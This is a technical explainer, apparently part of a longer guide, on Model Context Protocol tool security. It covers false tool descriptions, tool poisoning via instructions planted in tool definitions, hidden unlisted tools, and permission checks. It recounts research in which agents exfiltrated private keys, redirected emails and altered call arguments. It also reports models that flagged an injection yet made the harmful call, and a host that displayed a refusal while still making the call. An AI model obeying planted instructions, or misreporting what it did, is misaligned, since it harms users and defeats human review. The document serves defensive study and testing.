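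The same correction counts more heavily against the reverse question, which asks a model what is wrong with each tool. Used alone, that question led the model to report problems in 53 consistent tools in the sample. The flagged half contained only eight consistent tools, so at least 45 of the 53 came from the 200 cleared tools. At that rate, the question would produce about 3,400 false alarms across the collection, against about 2,200 real mismatches, so most of the problems the model reported would probably not be real.

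In a second test, the researchers altered 280 consistent tools to create a mismatch in each, with 40 for each subtype. The checker caught 263, including all 40 examples of data leakage. Of the 17 it missed, 14 were ambiguous descriptions. Artificial examples may be easier to catch than real ones, but a vague description is probably more likely to get past the checker than an undisclosed upload.

### What happens when an agent relies on a false description

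Shi and colleagues inspected real cases by hand and sorted the consequences into five kinds. The mildest is a failed task. For example, one tool was described as providing local weather forecasts, but its code looked up exchange rates, which a user would probably notice.

In other cases the tool did something the agent had no reason to expect. According to its description, a tool for submitting orders to MAX, a cryptocurrency exchange, required the user to approve each order first, but the code submitted orders immediately. This is partly overclaiming under the checker's categories, and the missing feature was a safety check. An administrator who believed the description might switch off the host's own approval prompt as a duplicate. Another tool was described as running database queries "safely", but its code ran any command and saved the changes.

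Some tools had unexpected side effects. One returned a document's text but also saved an intermediate file on each call, and these files could slowly fill a disk. Another saved generated code and also changed the file's permissions.

Privacy harms are harder for the user to notice. One PDF converter's description presented the conversion as local, but the code uploaded each file to an outside service. A tool for repeating a message back also returned a secret key from the computer's settings, exposing the key to the model. The fifth kind of consequence is deliberate abuse, since an attacker could create any of these mismatches on purpose. This differs from tool poisoning, where the description contains instructions for the model but may still describe the code accurately.

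The researchers read this code but did not run the tools against live services. The cases show what the code would do, but how often agents have caused harm this way is unknown.

### Why other studies report different rates

*Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code in 10,240 MCP sources. In 1,393 (13.6%), less than 80% of the functions in the code matched the documentation. That percentage is close to the Fudan figure, but it counts whole sources rather than tools. The study also used README and manifest files, which people read before they install a source, rather than the definitions that the model receives. For example, the documentation for a brokerage source, `longport-mcp`, omitted its functions for submitting and cancelling trades, so a manager could approve it for looking up share prices without learning that it can trade.

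The study also ignored overclaiming, which is harmless under its threat model. The cryptocurrency tool with no approval step suggests that overclaiming can do harm. Shi and colleagues rebuilt the method and tested it on their own labelled sample, where it found 90 of the 197 inconsistent tools.

Popularity was a poor guide to how well a source matched its description. Li and colleagues found a match below 40% in 3.5% of sources with fewer than ten stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like, and in none of the 19 sources with at least 10,000 stars. But the share with a complete match also fell, from 53.5% of the least popular group to 21% (four) of those 19. This may be because popular projects have more functions to document.

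Wu, Li and Liu (2026) found a much higher rate in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*. They examined 49,943 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent, and 80.0% had at least one deviation between declared and actual capabilities. Skills can include access to files, credentials and the command line, and the study counted any deviation in its taxonomy, so the figure is weak evidence of how many MCP tools have a false description.

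All these rates depend on which sources the researchers could collect. Afsar (2026) argues in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* that many studies favour sources that work. To avoid this, Afsar drew 400 sources at random from a census of 24,135. In the random draw, 58.8% of tools lacked the optional safety annotations, compared with 41.5% in a hand-picked set. The Fudan checker doesn't need a working source, so this bias may affect it less. But its sample contains no closed sources and none written in other languages, and those could be better or worse.

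General security scanners can't replace this check. The best of the four that Shi and colleagues tried flagged 50 of the 197 inconsistent tools. Its developers had built it to find other problems. Scanners also raise many false alarms. *Rethinking MCP Security* tested eight of them and reported that 96.89% of the sources the researchers could interact with were flagged by at least one scanner, while the average precision was 45.53%.

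### Testing a tool whose code is closed

Suppose the retailer bought the `orders` software from a vendor and has no source code. The retailer can still run a copy in a container, an isolated environment on a computer, with a test account and invented customers. The tester then calls each tool and records files, network traffic and database changes during the call.

The sandbox in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) runs MCP sources in containers and logs the requests they send to outside services. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) records protocol messages, error output and blocked attempts to open files. It detects outside connections only when they appear in the output it captures, unless someone turns on a separate network monitor or network policy. An undisclosed transfer may not appear in that output, so the tester should record traffic from outside the program.

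For `export_report`, a test could go as follows:

1. Save a copy of the files and database, then leave the source idle for an hour to learn what traffic it produces by itself.
2. Call the tool with an ordinary date range, and note every file, database change and outside address that appears.
3. Restore the saved copy and repeat the same call several times.
4. Try other inputs, including an empty date range, a very long one and an invalid one.
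5. Compare everything recorded with the description.

The repetitions matter because some tools give different answers to identical calls. *ProbeID* (2026), which describes a method for recognizing tools by their behaviour, ran each test call three times to measure this variation. A weather source's air-quality reading, for example, correctly changed between calls. Without this baseline, a tester could mistake ordinary variation for a hidden effect.

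Invented data helps trace where information goes. *My Credentials, Please* used fake credentials to test whether a tool returned a file's contents, so the test exposed no real secrets. The retailer could likewise give each test customer an email address that appears nowhere else. If an advertisement arrives at one of these addresses, somebody has passed on the customer list.

This trick is especially useful when the vendor runs the source on its own computers, because the retailer then sees only the messages between the host and the source and cannot record what the source sends elsewhere. The retailer can check the test account for changes and watch the invented addresses, but the source may still copy data to another company without leaving any sign the retailer can see. To cover that case, the retailer would need the vendor's logs, an independent audit or a contract.

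Tests can confirm an undeclared effect much more easily than they can rule one out. If a tool has such an effect on a fraction *p* of calls, the chance that *n* independent test calls all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1%, 100 calls will all miss it about 37% of the time. The chance of missing it is higher if the effect depends on something the tests never include, such as a large order, a particular country or the last day of the month. A source might also save data and send it overnight, or behave differently for an account that looks like a test.

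Researchers often avoid calling tools that change things, so the tools with the most serious consequences often go untested. *ProbeID* allowed only read-only calls, and *MCP-SandboxScan* tries only calls that it classifies as non-destructive. The retailer can test such a tool by calling `refund_order` on an invented order, provided that the test account connects to a test payment system.

A tester's report should distinguish "no evidence" from "no effect". *SkillConsist* (2026), a checker for agent skills, compares a declared behaviour with the corresponding code and labels the result supported, contradicted or, if the evidence is incomplete, unknown. If 30 calls to `get_order` change nothing in the database, a tester can fairly label the claim that the tool makes no changes there "supported" for those calls, but whether the vendor keeps a copy of each query is still unknown.

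The result also applies only to the copy tested. When the *ProbeID* researchers reinstalled four sources at the same recorded versions, three tools behaved differently. Checking the format of later calls might not reveal such a change. *ToolContractGate* (2026), which compares calls with an approved definition, acknowledges that a tool can still pass after its code starts writing records if its name, inputs and read-only label stay the same.

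### Descriptions that are true but unhelpful

A description can match the code and still explain the tool poorly. Researchers call recurring weaknesses of this kind "smells", a software engineering term for signs of poor design. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) had three language models grade 856 tool descriptions from 103 sources on six qualities, including purpose, limitations and examples. An average below 3 out of 5 on any quality counted as a smell.

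By this standard, 97.1% of the descriptions had at least one smell, and 56% failed to make the tool's purpose clear. The researchers found no significant difference between sources from companies such as PayPal and those from volunteers. PayPal's `create_invoice` tool had the description "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." This may be accurate, but it doesn't help the model decide when to use the tool. The share of descriptions that are false could therefore be much lower than 97.1%.

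In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) assessed 10,831 sources on accuracy and other criteria, and found wrong explanations of a tool's inputs in 3,449 of them, nearly a third. Such an error can matter as much as a wrong description of the tool itself. If the definition of `refund_order` gives the amount in euros but the code reads it as cents, the model will refund a hundredth of what the customer is owed.

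Better descriptions help, though not always. Hasan and colleagues used a language model and records of real calls to rewrite the tool descriptions for a benchmark of 231 tasks, then tested four models from 2025. The median gain in tasks completed was 5.85 percentage points, but results got worse in four of the 24 combinations of model and subject area. The number of steps also rose by a median of 67.46%, which makes an agent slower and more expensive.

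The extra steps may be avoidable. For three of the four models, the researchers took the "before" results from an earlier study. They ran both the "before" and "after" tests themselves only for Qwen3-Next-80B. Its completion rate rose from 15.58% to 21.21% of tasks, and its average number of steps fell from 9.46 to 6.97. This model also received shorter descriptions, which covered purpose, guidelines and limitations but not examples or explanations of the inputs. In a further test, removing the examples caused no statistically significant loss, so a developer with limited space can probably cut those first.

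Wording also affects which tool a model chooses. When Wang and colleagues offered models several sources that did the same thing, the models chose the one whose description met the researchers' standard 72% of the time, against a baseline of 20%. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) gave small models the same tool with three different descriptions. On one set of tasks, Phi-4 called it in 45% of attempts with one description and 92% with another. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found edits to tool descriptions that greatly increased how often models used a tool.

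Larger and newer models may respond less strongly to a description's wording, but a model's repeated choice of one tool over another is still weak evidence that the tool works better or that its description is true. A developer can get a model to prefer a tool by rewriting one sentence of its description, without changing the code.

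## Screening descriptions for instructions aimed at the model

In tool poisoning, an attacker plants instructions for the model in a tool's description, such as to read a private file or change the recipient of an email. Comparing the description with the code may not reveal these instructions, so a reviewer also has to look for text meant to make the model do something beyond using that tool.

### Why a description can act as an instruction

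When an employee asks about a late parcel, the host sends its own instructions, the tool definitions and the employee's question to the model. The model receives all of these as one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's documentation for its browser, says this is why models are open to prompt injection, in which a model follows an outsider's text as an instruction.

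Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no such separation, because they only predict the next token from all the text so far. David C adds that training and labels can make an attack harder, but that nobody may ever be able to rule it out.

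Tool definitions are difficult to screen because good ones contain instructions. The description of `get_order` might say "Use search_orders first if you don't know the order number", and the model should follow it. A poisoned sentence can be phrased the same way, so a reviewer has to judge what the instruction covers. A definition may reasonably explain how to use its own tool and related tools from the same source. There is no good reason for it to request unrelated files, tell the model to keep something from the user, or change how the model uses another company's tools.

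### Harm from a tool that nobody calls

Before picking a tool, the model reads every definition the host provides, so a poisoned definition can cause harm even if the model never calls that tool.

Suppose the retailer's agent uses both `orders` and the courier's source, and someone has tampered with one of the courier's tool definitions. An employee asks the agent to correct a customer's address. The tampered definition could lead the model to call `update_address` with a different address, and `orders` would accept the call because it carries a valid support credential. The courier's records might show only that the host requested a tool list.

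An allowlist may not prevent this. If the host blocks calls to the courier's tools but still includes their definitions in the model's input, the text can still influence calls to `orders`. The administrator should also keep the definitions of blocked tools out of the input. Running the courier's tool in a container would not expose the problem, because the tool's code is not involved.

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" and demonstrated the attack on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In the first experiment, a user asked the agent to add two numbers with a tool from a malicious source, and the agent sent that source the user's private login keys. In the second, the agent was connected to a trusted email source and a malicious one, and it sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient.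 Invariant Labs develops security software for agents, so it had a commercial interest in the subject, but the demonstrations showed that the attack was possible.

Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, tested cross-source influence on four hosts with up to three models each, making five attempts per combination. It worked in most settings on Cursor, Windsurf and Cline. Claude Desktop sometimes blocked the call, but at other times it displayed a refusal and made the call anyway. *MCPXKIT* (2025) reported success above 70% for the same kind of influence, with ten attempts per case. These trials were too small to give reliable rates.

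### What MCPTox measured in 2025

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, which used 45 real MCP sources with 353 tools. The researchers wrote 1,348 test cases with help from language models and checked them by hand. Each case paired an ordinary user request with a poisoned tool definition. The researchers put the definition into the model's input alongside the source's genuine tools and recorded which calls the model requested. They counted an attack as successful if the model tried to use a genuine tool for the harmful action.

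The attacks' average success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%. The rate was highest for OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%, and close to the average for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 34.3%. The most successful kind of attack, at 46.7%, changed an argument in a tool call that the user wanted. A user may easily miss this because the agent calls the tool they expected.

Models rarely recognized the attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. Most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the poisoned text. In another 18.9% of failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself, which the researchers didn't count as a success but is still unsafe.

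The MCPTox researchers concluded that more capable models were often more vulnerable because they are better at following instructions. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from tests of nine models. The MCPTox results support this conclusion more clearly for reasoning than for model size. When the researchers switched on step-by-step reasoning in four sizes of the Qwen3 model, the attack success rate rose by 22 to 35 percentage points in each. But the 14-billion-parameter version was less vulnerable than the 8-billion one, and the largest version was less vulnerable than the second largest.

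A model that resists instructions in tool results could still be highly vulnerable to poisoned tool definitions, so a developer may not learn much about one from testing the other. Wang and colleagues took attack texts from InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark that puts instructions in tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8b followed 0.1% of these texts, compared with 41.8% of those written for MCPTox.

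### Results for 2026 models

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested 18 models between 22 and 24 July 2026. They ran 45 attack scenarios on each model through eleven frameworks (software libraries for building agents) and one direct connection without a framework. They let the tools actually run, planted a fake secret in a folder, and set up a server to record anything that reached the attacker's address.

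Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 combinations that produced a result, or 22.9%. The secret reached the attacker's server in 255 of these attacks, or 2.8% of the combinations. In another 487, the agent contacted the server without delivering the secret. The remaining 1,371 were harmful calls with no recorded contact, but 1,067 of them went to dummy tools that could not send anything. A real attacker's tools might have sent the data on, so 2.8% probably understates the risk.

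The model made a large difference:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newest models had the lowest rates, so the 2025 pattern of more capable models being more vulnerable does not hold here. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of its 530 tests, citing the poisoned description. But Mistral Large 3 did much worse than its predecessor, so newer models were not always safer.

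Some of the low rates may be misleading. The scenarios came from published techniques, so developers may have trained their models on similar examples. The researchers also did not measure how well each model completed the tasks without poisoning, and a model that rarely calls tools would look resistant. This might help explain why only 3.6% of these attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-R1, compared with 70.9% in MCPTox, though the two studies also used different texts and scoring.

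A model may also recognize an attack and still carry it out. In four of its ten failures, Sonnet 5 described the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call. Li and Gao saw similar behavior in Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. A host should therefore check which calls the model requested, even if the model's answer contains a warning.

A low average rate can also hide a persistent problem. Shaikh and Montaruli ran the experiment twice, and 93.5% of the combinations had the same outcome both times. This suggests that a definition that works against a model once will probably work again. A definition that stays in the model's input all day could therefore affect many conversations.

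The choice of framework mattered less. Nine of the twelve setups had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none deliberately checked descriptions for instructions. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, mainly because it refuses to register two tools with the same name, which stopped 14 scenarios before the model saw them. AG2's rate was 4.6%, but the researchers attribute this to how it runs tools and advise against treating AG2 as a secure choice.

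Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about these and related weaknesses to four organizations, which rejected them all. LangChain replied that its library should pass on information exactly as the source provides it. Microsoft said its AutoGen documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. Both positions are defensible for a library whose users choose their own sources, but they mean a retailer can't assume its framework screens anything.

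### What the approval screen shows

Invariant Labs recommended that hosts display tool descriptions and mark which parts the model reads. An approval screen may show less than this. In the first Cursor experiment, the user had to approve the call, but the screen omitted part of the arguments, including a private key.

Li and Gao found that three of the four hosts they examined hid arguments and results by default. After the agent sent an email to the attacker, the user saw only a confirmation that the email had been sent. A host should therefore show the complete definition when someone adds a source, and the complete arguments before the agent does something consequential, such as changing an address.

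Approval prompts become less useful as their number grows. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) compared seven MCP hosts and warned that users who face many requests may approve them in batches without reading them. The retailer could have one reviewer read all six `orders` definitions and the source's `instructions` field before anyone uses the agent. Support staff would then see prompts only for refunds and address changes.

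### Pattern scanners

Reading every definition is practical for six tools but slow for thousands. A pattern scanner compares each definition with a fixed set of rules and flags matches, such as a command followed by a web address. It is fast and doesn't need a language model, which the definition could influence.

Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that checks descriptions for instructions aimed at the model, and tested it on 45 attack scenarios of their own. It rejected 20 of them, and also flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions from public sources. Six of the nine false alarms were ordinary references to another tool from the same source, such as advice to use `search_orders` first. Some of the 25 scenarios it missed did not put their instructions in a description, so no description scanner could have caught them.

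Cisco's MCP scanner did worse in another test. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) ran it on 1,907 recorded sessions with only its offline pattern rules. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the malicious sessions and 16.3% of the others, so its alerts didn't help identify malicious sessions. Some attackers had changed only the tool's code, which partly explains the low detection rate but not the false alarms.

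David C is wary of blocking known phrases because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. A developer can add rules after each new attack, but each rule may also match honest descriptions.

### Classifiers

A classifier judges a description as a whole and decides whether it is malicious. It may be a program trained on labelled examples or a general language model. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026) reported good results from trained classifiers, found no single feature that marked a description as malicious, and concluded that the overall context mattered.

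A detector that does well on one collection of skills may do poorly on another. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tested detectors, including a trained classifier, on agent skills from sources absent from the classifier's training data. The classifier caught 95.6% of the malicious skills but also flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. Two ready-made scanners flagged only about 1% or less of the harmless skills but caught at most 2.5% of the malicious ones.

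Adding a language model to a scanner doesn't necessarily improve it. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's scanner for skills caught 73 of 80 malicious skills (91%) and flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. It did worse on both counts when it also used a small language model, Qwen3 8B: it caught 85% of the malicious skills and flagged 40 of the harmless ones. A larger model might do better. Skills consist largely of instructions, so false alarms may be more common with them than with tool definitions.

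Screening raises false alarms partly because powerful tools can sound dangerous. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) found that a language model judging tools by their descriptions labelled legitimate but powerful ones as unsafe. Such a model might flag `refund_order` because the tool moves money. In *MalTool* (2026), two researchers inspected the code and descriptions of 200 real tools that a scanner had flagged and found that none showed explicit malicious behaviour.

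### A screening example

Suppose the retailer screens 1,000 descriptions to build a catalogue of tools for its staff, and five are poisoned. Suppose also that the scanner detects 95% of poisoned descriptions and flags 2% of harmless ones.

```
true alerts         5 × 0.95  =  4.75   (about 5)
false alerts      995 × 0.02  = 19.90   (about 20)
real share of alerts          =  4.75 / 24.65  ≈ 19%
```

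About four out of five alerts are false, even though the scanner is much better than most in the published tests. It wrongly flags only a small share of harmless descriptions, but these outnumber poisoned ones 199 to 1.

The scanner is still useful. If a careful review takes five minutes, the retailer can check 25 alerts in about two hours, while reading all 1,000 descriptions would take 83 hours. One description in 200 is poisoned before screening, compared with an expected one in about 3,900 among those the scanner clears. However, if the scanner's errors are independent, the chance that it catches all five poisoned descriptions is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. That leaves about a 23% chance that at least one gets through, and one may be enough to affect tools from other sources.

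The next table applies measured rates to the same 1,000 descriptions. The comparison is rough because the tests used attack scenarios, sessions and skills rather than a random sample of tool descriptions.

| Scanner | True alerts | False alerts | Real share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scanner | 4.8 | 20 | 19% |
| Shaikh and Montaruli's pattern scanner | 2.2 | 72 | 3% |
| Cisco's offline pattern rules | 0.8 | 162 | 0.5% |
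| Trained classifier for skills | 4.8 | 621 | 0.8% |

Poisoned descriptions may be much rarer than five in 1,000. In 2025, Li and Gao collected more than 52,000 entries from four registries. They ran a checker on sources from those registries and found 18 with suspicious descriptions, though the checker may have missed others. If one description in 10,000 is poisoned, the hypothetical scanner would raise about 210 false alerts for every real one.

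At that rate, a reviewer may start dismissing alerts without reading them. The retailer could avoid this by automatically rejecting every flagged tool, but it would lose many useful ones. It could instead postpone screening until someone asks for a particular source, so that a reviewer has few enough definitions to read them all.

### Separating untrusted text from instructions

Hosts can also tell the model which text to distrust. Chrome's guidance for WebMCP, dated 9 June 2026, warns developers about "malicious manifests", meaning tool definitions in which a website hides instructions. It recommends spotlighting untrusted content, which means the host marks the text and tells the model to treat it as data.

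The simplest method puts markers around the text. Chrome for Developers considers this suitable only when the risk is low. A stronger method converts the text into another format before the model receives it, but this makes the text about a third longer and takes more effort. Neither method makes the model safe, and according to Chrome's guidance, nobody can guarantee safety inside the model.

Spotlighting fits tool results better than tool definitions. The model can treat a customer's comment purely as data, but it has to follow some of the text in a definition to use the tool correctly. If the host tells the model to ignore all instructions in definitions, the model may also ignore the advice to call `search_orders` first. Chrome recommends running a classifier on tool descriptions before the agent executes any tool.

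Another approach is to replace the source's text with a new description generated from the tool's code. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) describes one such proposal, called TRUSTDESC. This approach could remove both inaccurate claims and planted instructions, but it works only if the code is available.

Chrome also suggests a "critic", a second language model that compares the planned call with the user's request, usually without seeing the untrusted text. If an employee asks the agent to change an address to 12 Mill Lane and the model puts a different street into `update_address`, the critic can stop the call without identifying why the street changed. The critic has less information to check against if the employee writes "use the address the courier has", because that request doesn't contain the correct street. For such requests, the host needs limits that don't depend on a model's judgement,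 such as a rule that an employee must confirm every new address.

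## Testing for actions the tool list leaves out

Screening a description and comparing it with the code both start from a definition the source has published. `run_query`, the hidden tool in the `orders` example, has no published definition, so a reviewer who works from the tool list won't find it. To find it, the reviewer has to read the source's code or send calls to the source and see which ones it carries out.

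### How a source comes to run a tool it doesn't list

A source handles `tools/list` and `tools/call` separately. For a call, it finds the function that matches the tool's name and runs it. Developers write this lookup in many ways. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, describe some MCP sources that connect each name directly to a function and others that assemble their tools while running. If the code for listing and the code for calling use different rules, the source may run a tool that it doesn't list.

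Suppose the developers of `orders` want support staff to see fewer tools than managers. They filter the tool list to drop any tool the caller's credential doesn't cover, but forget to add the same check to the code that runs tools. The source then leaves `run_query` off the support team's list but still runs it for anyone on the team who sends its name. The developers may not notice, because an agent usually picks tools from its list.

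Leftover functions have the same effect. A developer might write `run_query` to inspect the database while building the source, then delete its tool definition before launch but leave the function in place. Administrator functions can also stay callable because a maintenance program still uses them.

A single general tool on the source's list can allow many actions. An entry for `run_query` could cover reading customer records, changing prices and deleting orders, depending on the query. Huang and colleagues found an open-source tool that passed the caller's arguments straight to Git, a program that tracks changes to code. Because Git can start other programs, a caller could use the tool to run commands unrelated to tracking code.

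There may also be a second route to the same system. The retailer might have an older reporting program that connects to the order database and accepts the support credential. If that program can delete orders, removing `delete_order` from the `orders` source doesn't prevent deletions. A test of `orders` alone would miss this route, so the retailer should also list the other programs that can reach the database.

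### How an agent learns the name of an unlisted tool

An agent can only call a hidden tool if it has the name. It may find the name in an old copy of the tool list, a document, another source's tool description or an earlier call in the same conversation. It may also guess the name if it is an easy one, such as `run_query`.

Li and Gao tested this last case. After the agent had successfully used a tool, the user removed the source that provided it, then asked for the tool again in the same conversation. The tool was missing from the current list, but the model could still read about the earlier call. Li and Gao call this a "context-dangling tool".

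Li and Gao tested Cursor, Windsurf and Cline with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4 only. They made 50 attempts, five with each pair of host and model. None of the four hosts checked whether the tool the model requested was still on the current list. On Cline, the model requested the missing tool every time. Windsurf handled the problem best. Li and Gao suggest that the hosts' instructions to the model explain the difference, because the tool list and the conversation were the same.

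The calls in this experiment could fail harmlessly because the source was gone. If a source's developers had removed a tool from the list but left its function working, the same call could succeed. This could easily happen in ordinary use, since all four hosts save old conversations and reopening one brings back the names of its tools. Li and Gao ran these tests in 2025, and newer hosts and models may behave differently. As in their other tests, five attempts per pair show only that the problem can occur.

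### What the MCP specification requires

The July 2026 specification doesn't explicitly require a source to refuse calls to a tool it has left off the caller's list. A source that runs `run_query` for the support credential probably breaks the Model Context Protocol's general requirement for proper access controls, but an auditor can't be sure without knowing what the retailer meant the credential to allow.

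Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. If a source uses it over HTTP, the host must send an access token, a form of credential, with every request. The source must check that the token is valid and was issued for that source. A token can carry scopes, which are named permissions such as `orders:read`. If a request needs a scope that the token lacks, the source should reply with HTTP status code 403 ("forbidden"). Local sources that communicate over stdio should instead take their credentials from settings on the computer.

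A source can follow the token rules and still have a hidden tool. A valid token shows that the caller holds the support credential, but the source must also check whether that credential covers `run_query`. If its developers never wrote that check, the source will run any tool the caller can name.

### Checking permission on every call

The remedy is call-time authorization, in which the source checks on every call that this caller may use this tool. The simplest way to keep the list and the calls consistent is to use one function for both:

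```
on tools/list:  return permitted(caller)
on tools/call:  if tool is not in permitted(caller), refuse
                otherwise run the tool
```

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenPort Protocol*, propose a gateway that stands between agents and a company's applications, and define the list mathematically:

```
VisibleTools(a) = { t ∈ T | ReqScopes(t) ⊆ Scopes(a) and PolicyAllows(a, t) }
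```

Here *a* is the application that connects, and *T* is the set of all tools. ReqScopes(*t*) is the set of scopes tool *t* requires, and Scopes(*a*) is the set the application holds. A tool appears on the list if the application holds every scope the tool requires and no other policy excludes it, such as an administrator's decision to switch off all exports for the day.

Suppose `delete_order` requires the scope `orders:delete` and `run_query` requires `database:query`. The support credential has neither scope, so the formula excludes both tools. It includes the other six because the credential has the scopes they require. `orders` already returns this list, so a correct list alone doesn't solve the retailer's problem.

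OpenPort therefore has a separate rule for requests: the gateway must deny every request that the caller's scopes and the company's policies don't explicitly allow. The difference this makes is easy to write down, with the backslash meaning "except those in":

```
HiddenTools(a) = ExecutedTools(a) \ ListedTools(a)
```

For the support credential, this set currently contains `run_query`. If `orders` applied the same conditions to calls as to its list, the set would be empty.

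OpenPort also requires the gateway to record the requests it refuses and to stop accepting a credential as soon as an administrator revokes it. The records could alert the retailer to an agent that keeps trying to call `run_query`. But Zhu and colleagues assume that agents can reach the application only through the gateway, so the design wouldn't protect the order database from the older reporting program.

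Salapa (2026), in *Applying Anthropic Primitives at Large Enterprises*, describes a company gateway that uses the same function to list an agent's tools and to check its calls. When an agent requests its tools, the gateway looks up the caller's groups in the company directory and returns the tools those groups may use. When the agent calls a tool, the gateway works out the permitted set again and returns a 403 error if the tool isn't in it. Developers don't have to maintain a separate list of call permissions, and an employee who leaves the support group should lose access to that group's tools at the next call.

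The same design deliberately uses general tools. Salapa recommends one request tool for each connected system, which can send any request the credential allows. Salapa argues that developers can't write a separate tool for every action in every system, and that models already know how to write requests for common business software. This may well save work, but the gateway then controls only whether an agent may use the database, not which queries it may run. The retailer would have to limit queries in the database itself, for instance with an account that can read orders but not delete them.

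Salapa adds a review step for dangerous requests. The model must label each call as risky or not, and a new copy of the agent reviews the calls labeled risky. This may catch some mistakes, but only when the first model labels the dangerous call correctly. Using a database account without permission to delete orders blocks those deletions whatever the label.

A source should check the arguments in each call as well as the tool. The Agentic AI Foundation gives the example of a shopping-cart number, which identifies a cart but doesn't prove that the agent may use it. If the retailer's support team handles only British orders, `get_order` should check that the order is British. Without this check, an agent could read all of the company's orders through a tool that is on its list.

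### Sources that check once or not at all

Huang and colleagues measured how often open-source MCP sources check permission properly. Their checker traces the code from the point where a call starts to run a tool to any sensitive operation, such as reading a file or running a command, and looks for a permission check along the way. If it finds a check that may not always apply, it runs the source and tries the call.

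Of 6,137 sources, 2,846 (46.4%) were insecure. The study's breakdown counts another 2,554 as secure, which leaves 737 in neither group. Without those, the insecure share is 52.7%. Adding up the figures for each category of source gives these totals, with some sources in more than one row:

| Permission check | Sources |
|---|---|
| None | 1,279 |
| Once, with the result reused for later calls | 242 |
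| During calls, but incomplete or based on stored information | 1,639 |

Some sources for the messaging service Slack belong in the middle row. They log in once at startup with a powerful credential, then read or post messages for any program that can call them. Slack receives a valid credential each time, but the credential doesn't identify who made the request. If `orders` stored its permissions this way, a manager who logged in at nine could unintentionally allow the support agent to delete orders at ten.

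The study's totals don't support its abstract's claim that "most" MCP sources rely on lasting authorization of this kind. Even if every source in the second and third rows did, that would be at most 1,881, or less than a third of the sources studied. Missing checks and incomplete ones were both much more common than a single check at the start.

The 46.4% figure may also overstate how many of these sources attackers could exploit. Many local sources communicate only with the host that started them, and one without a permission check may be reasonably safe if no other program can reach it. The researchers analysed code and ran their own copies, so they did not measure how many live sources accept calls from strangers. The checker may also have missed some permission checks, which would make a secure source look insecure.

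Still, some of the faults were serious. In a separate review of 87 popular MCP projects, the researchers found eight in which an attacker might be able to run commands remotely. The developers of two said others had already reported similar problems, and a third project has since released a fix. In the main study, only 34.8% of the sources with more than 1,000 GitHub stars were secure, compared with 48.1% of those with 50 or fewer, although the popular group was small.

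Huang and colleagues recommend tying permissions to a session that the source creates during the `initialize` exchange. The protocol no longer has sessions or that exchange, according to the change list in Model Context Protocol (2026). Developers of a new HTTP source can instead check the token sent with each request. Huang and colleagues didn't compare tool lists with what sources would execute, so they give no estimate of how common hidden tools are.

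### An inventory test for the source's owner

The retailer's developers have the code for `orders`, so they can look for hidden tools systematically. They need a test copy with invented customers, a test payment system and the same permission settings as the live source. Then they can work through these steps:

1. Make an inventory of every action in the code, including debugging and administrator functions.
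2. Collect one credential of each type, such as support, warehouse and manager, plus an expired one. Include a test with no credential.
3. Request a fresh and complete tool list with each credential.
4. Call every action with each credential, using valid arguments, and restore the test data after each call.
5. Check the database to see what each call did, and compare the actions that ran with the list.

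For eight actions and five cases, this takes 40 calls, which a script can make in a few minutes. The inventory will probably take longer. Huang and colleagues' checker looks for seven ways of registering a tool. In a sample of 100 projects, it found every tool in the JavaScript and TypeScript projects but missed 5.92% of the tools in the Python projects, or about 19 of 321. Some sources create tool names only when they run, so the developers should also have the test copy print every name its calling code accepts.

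The test program should send its calls directly to the source, because an agent might never try `run_query`, and a host might block the call or send it to the wrong place. Li and Gao found that when two sources had tools with the same name, Cursor always called the one first in its list, even if the model had chosen the other.

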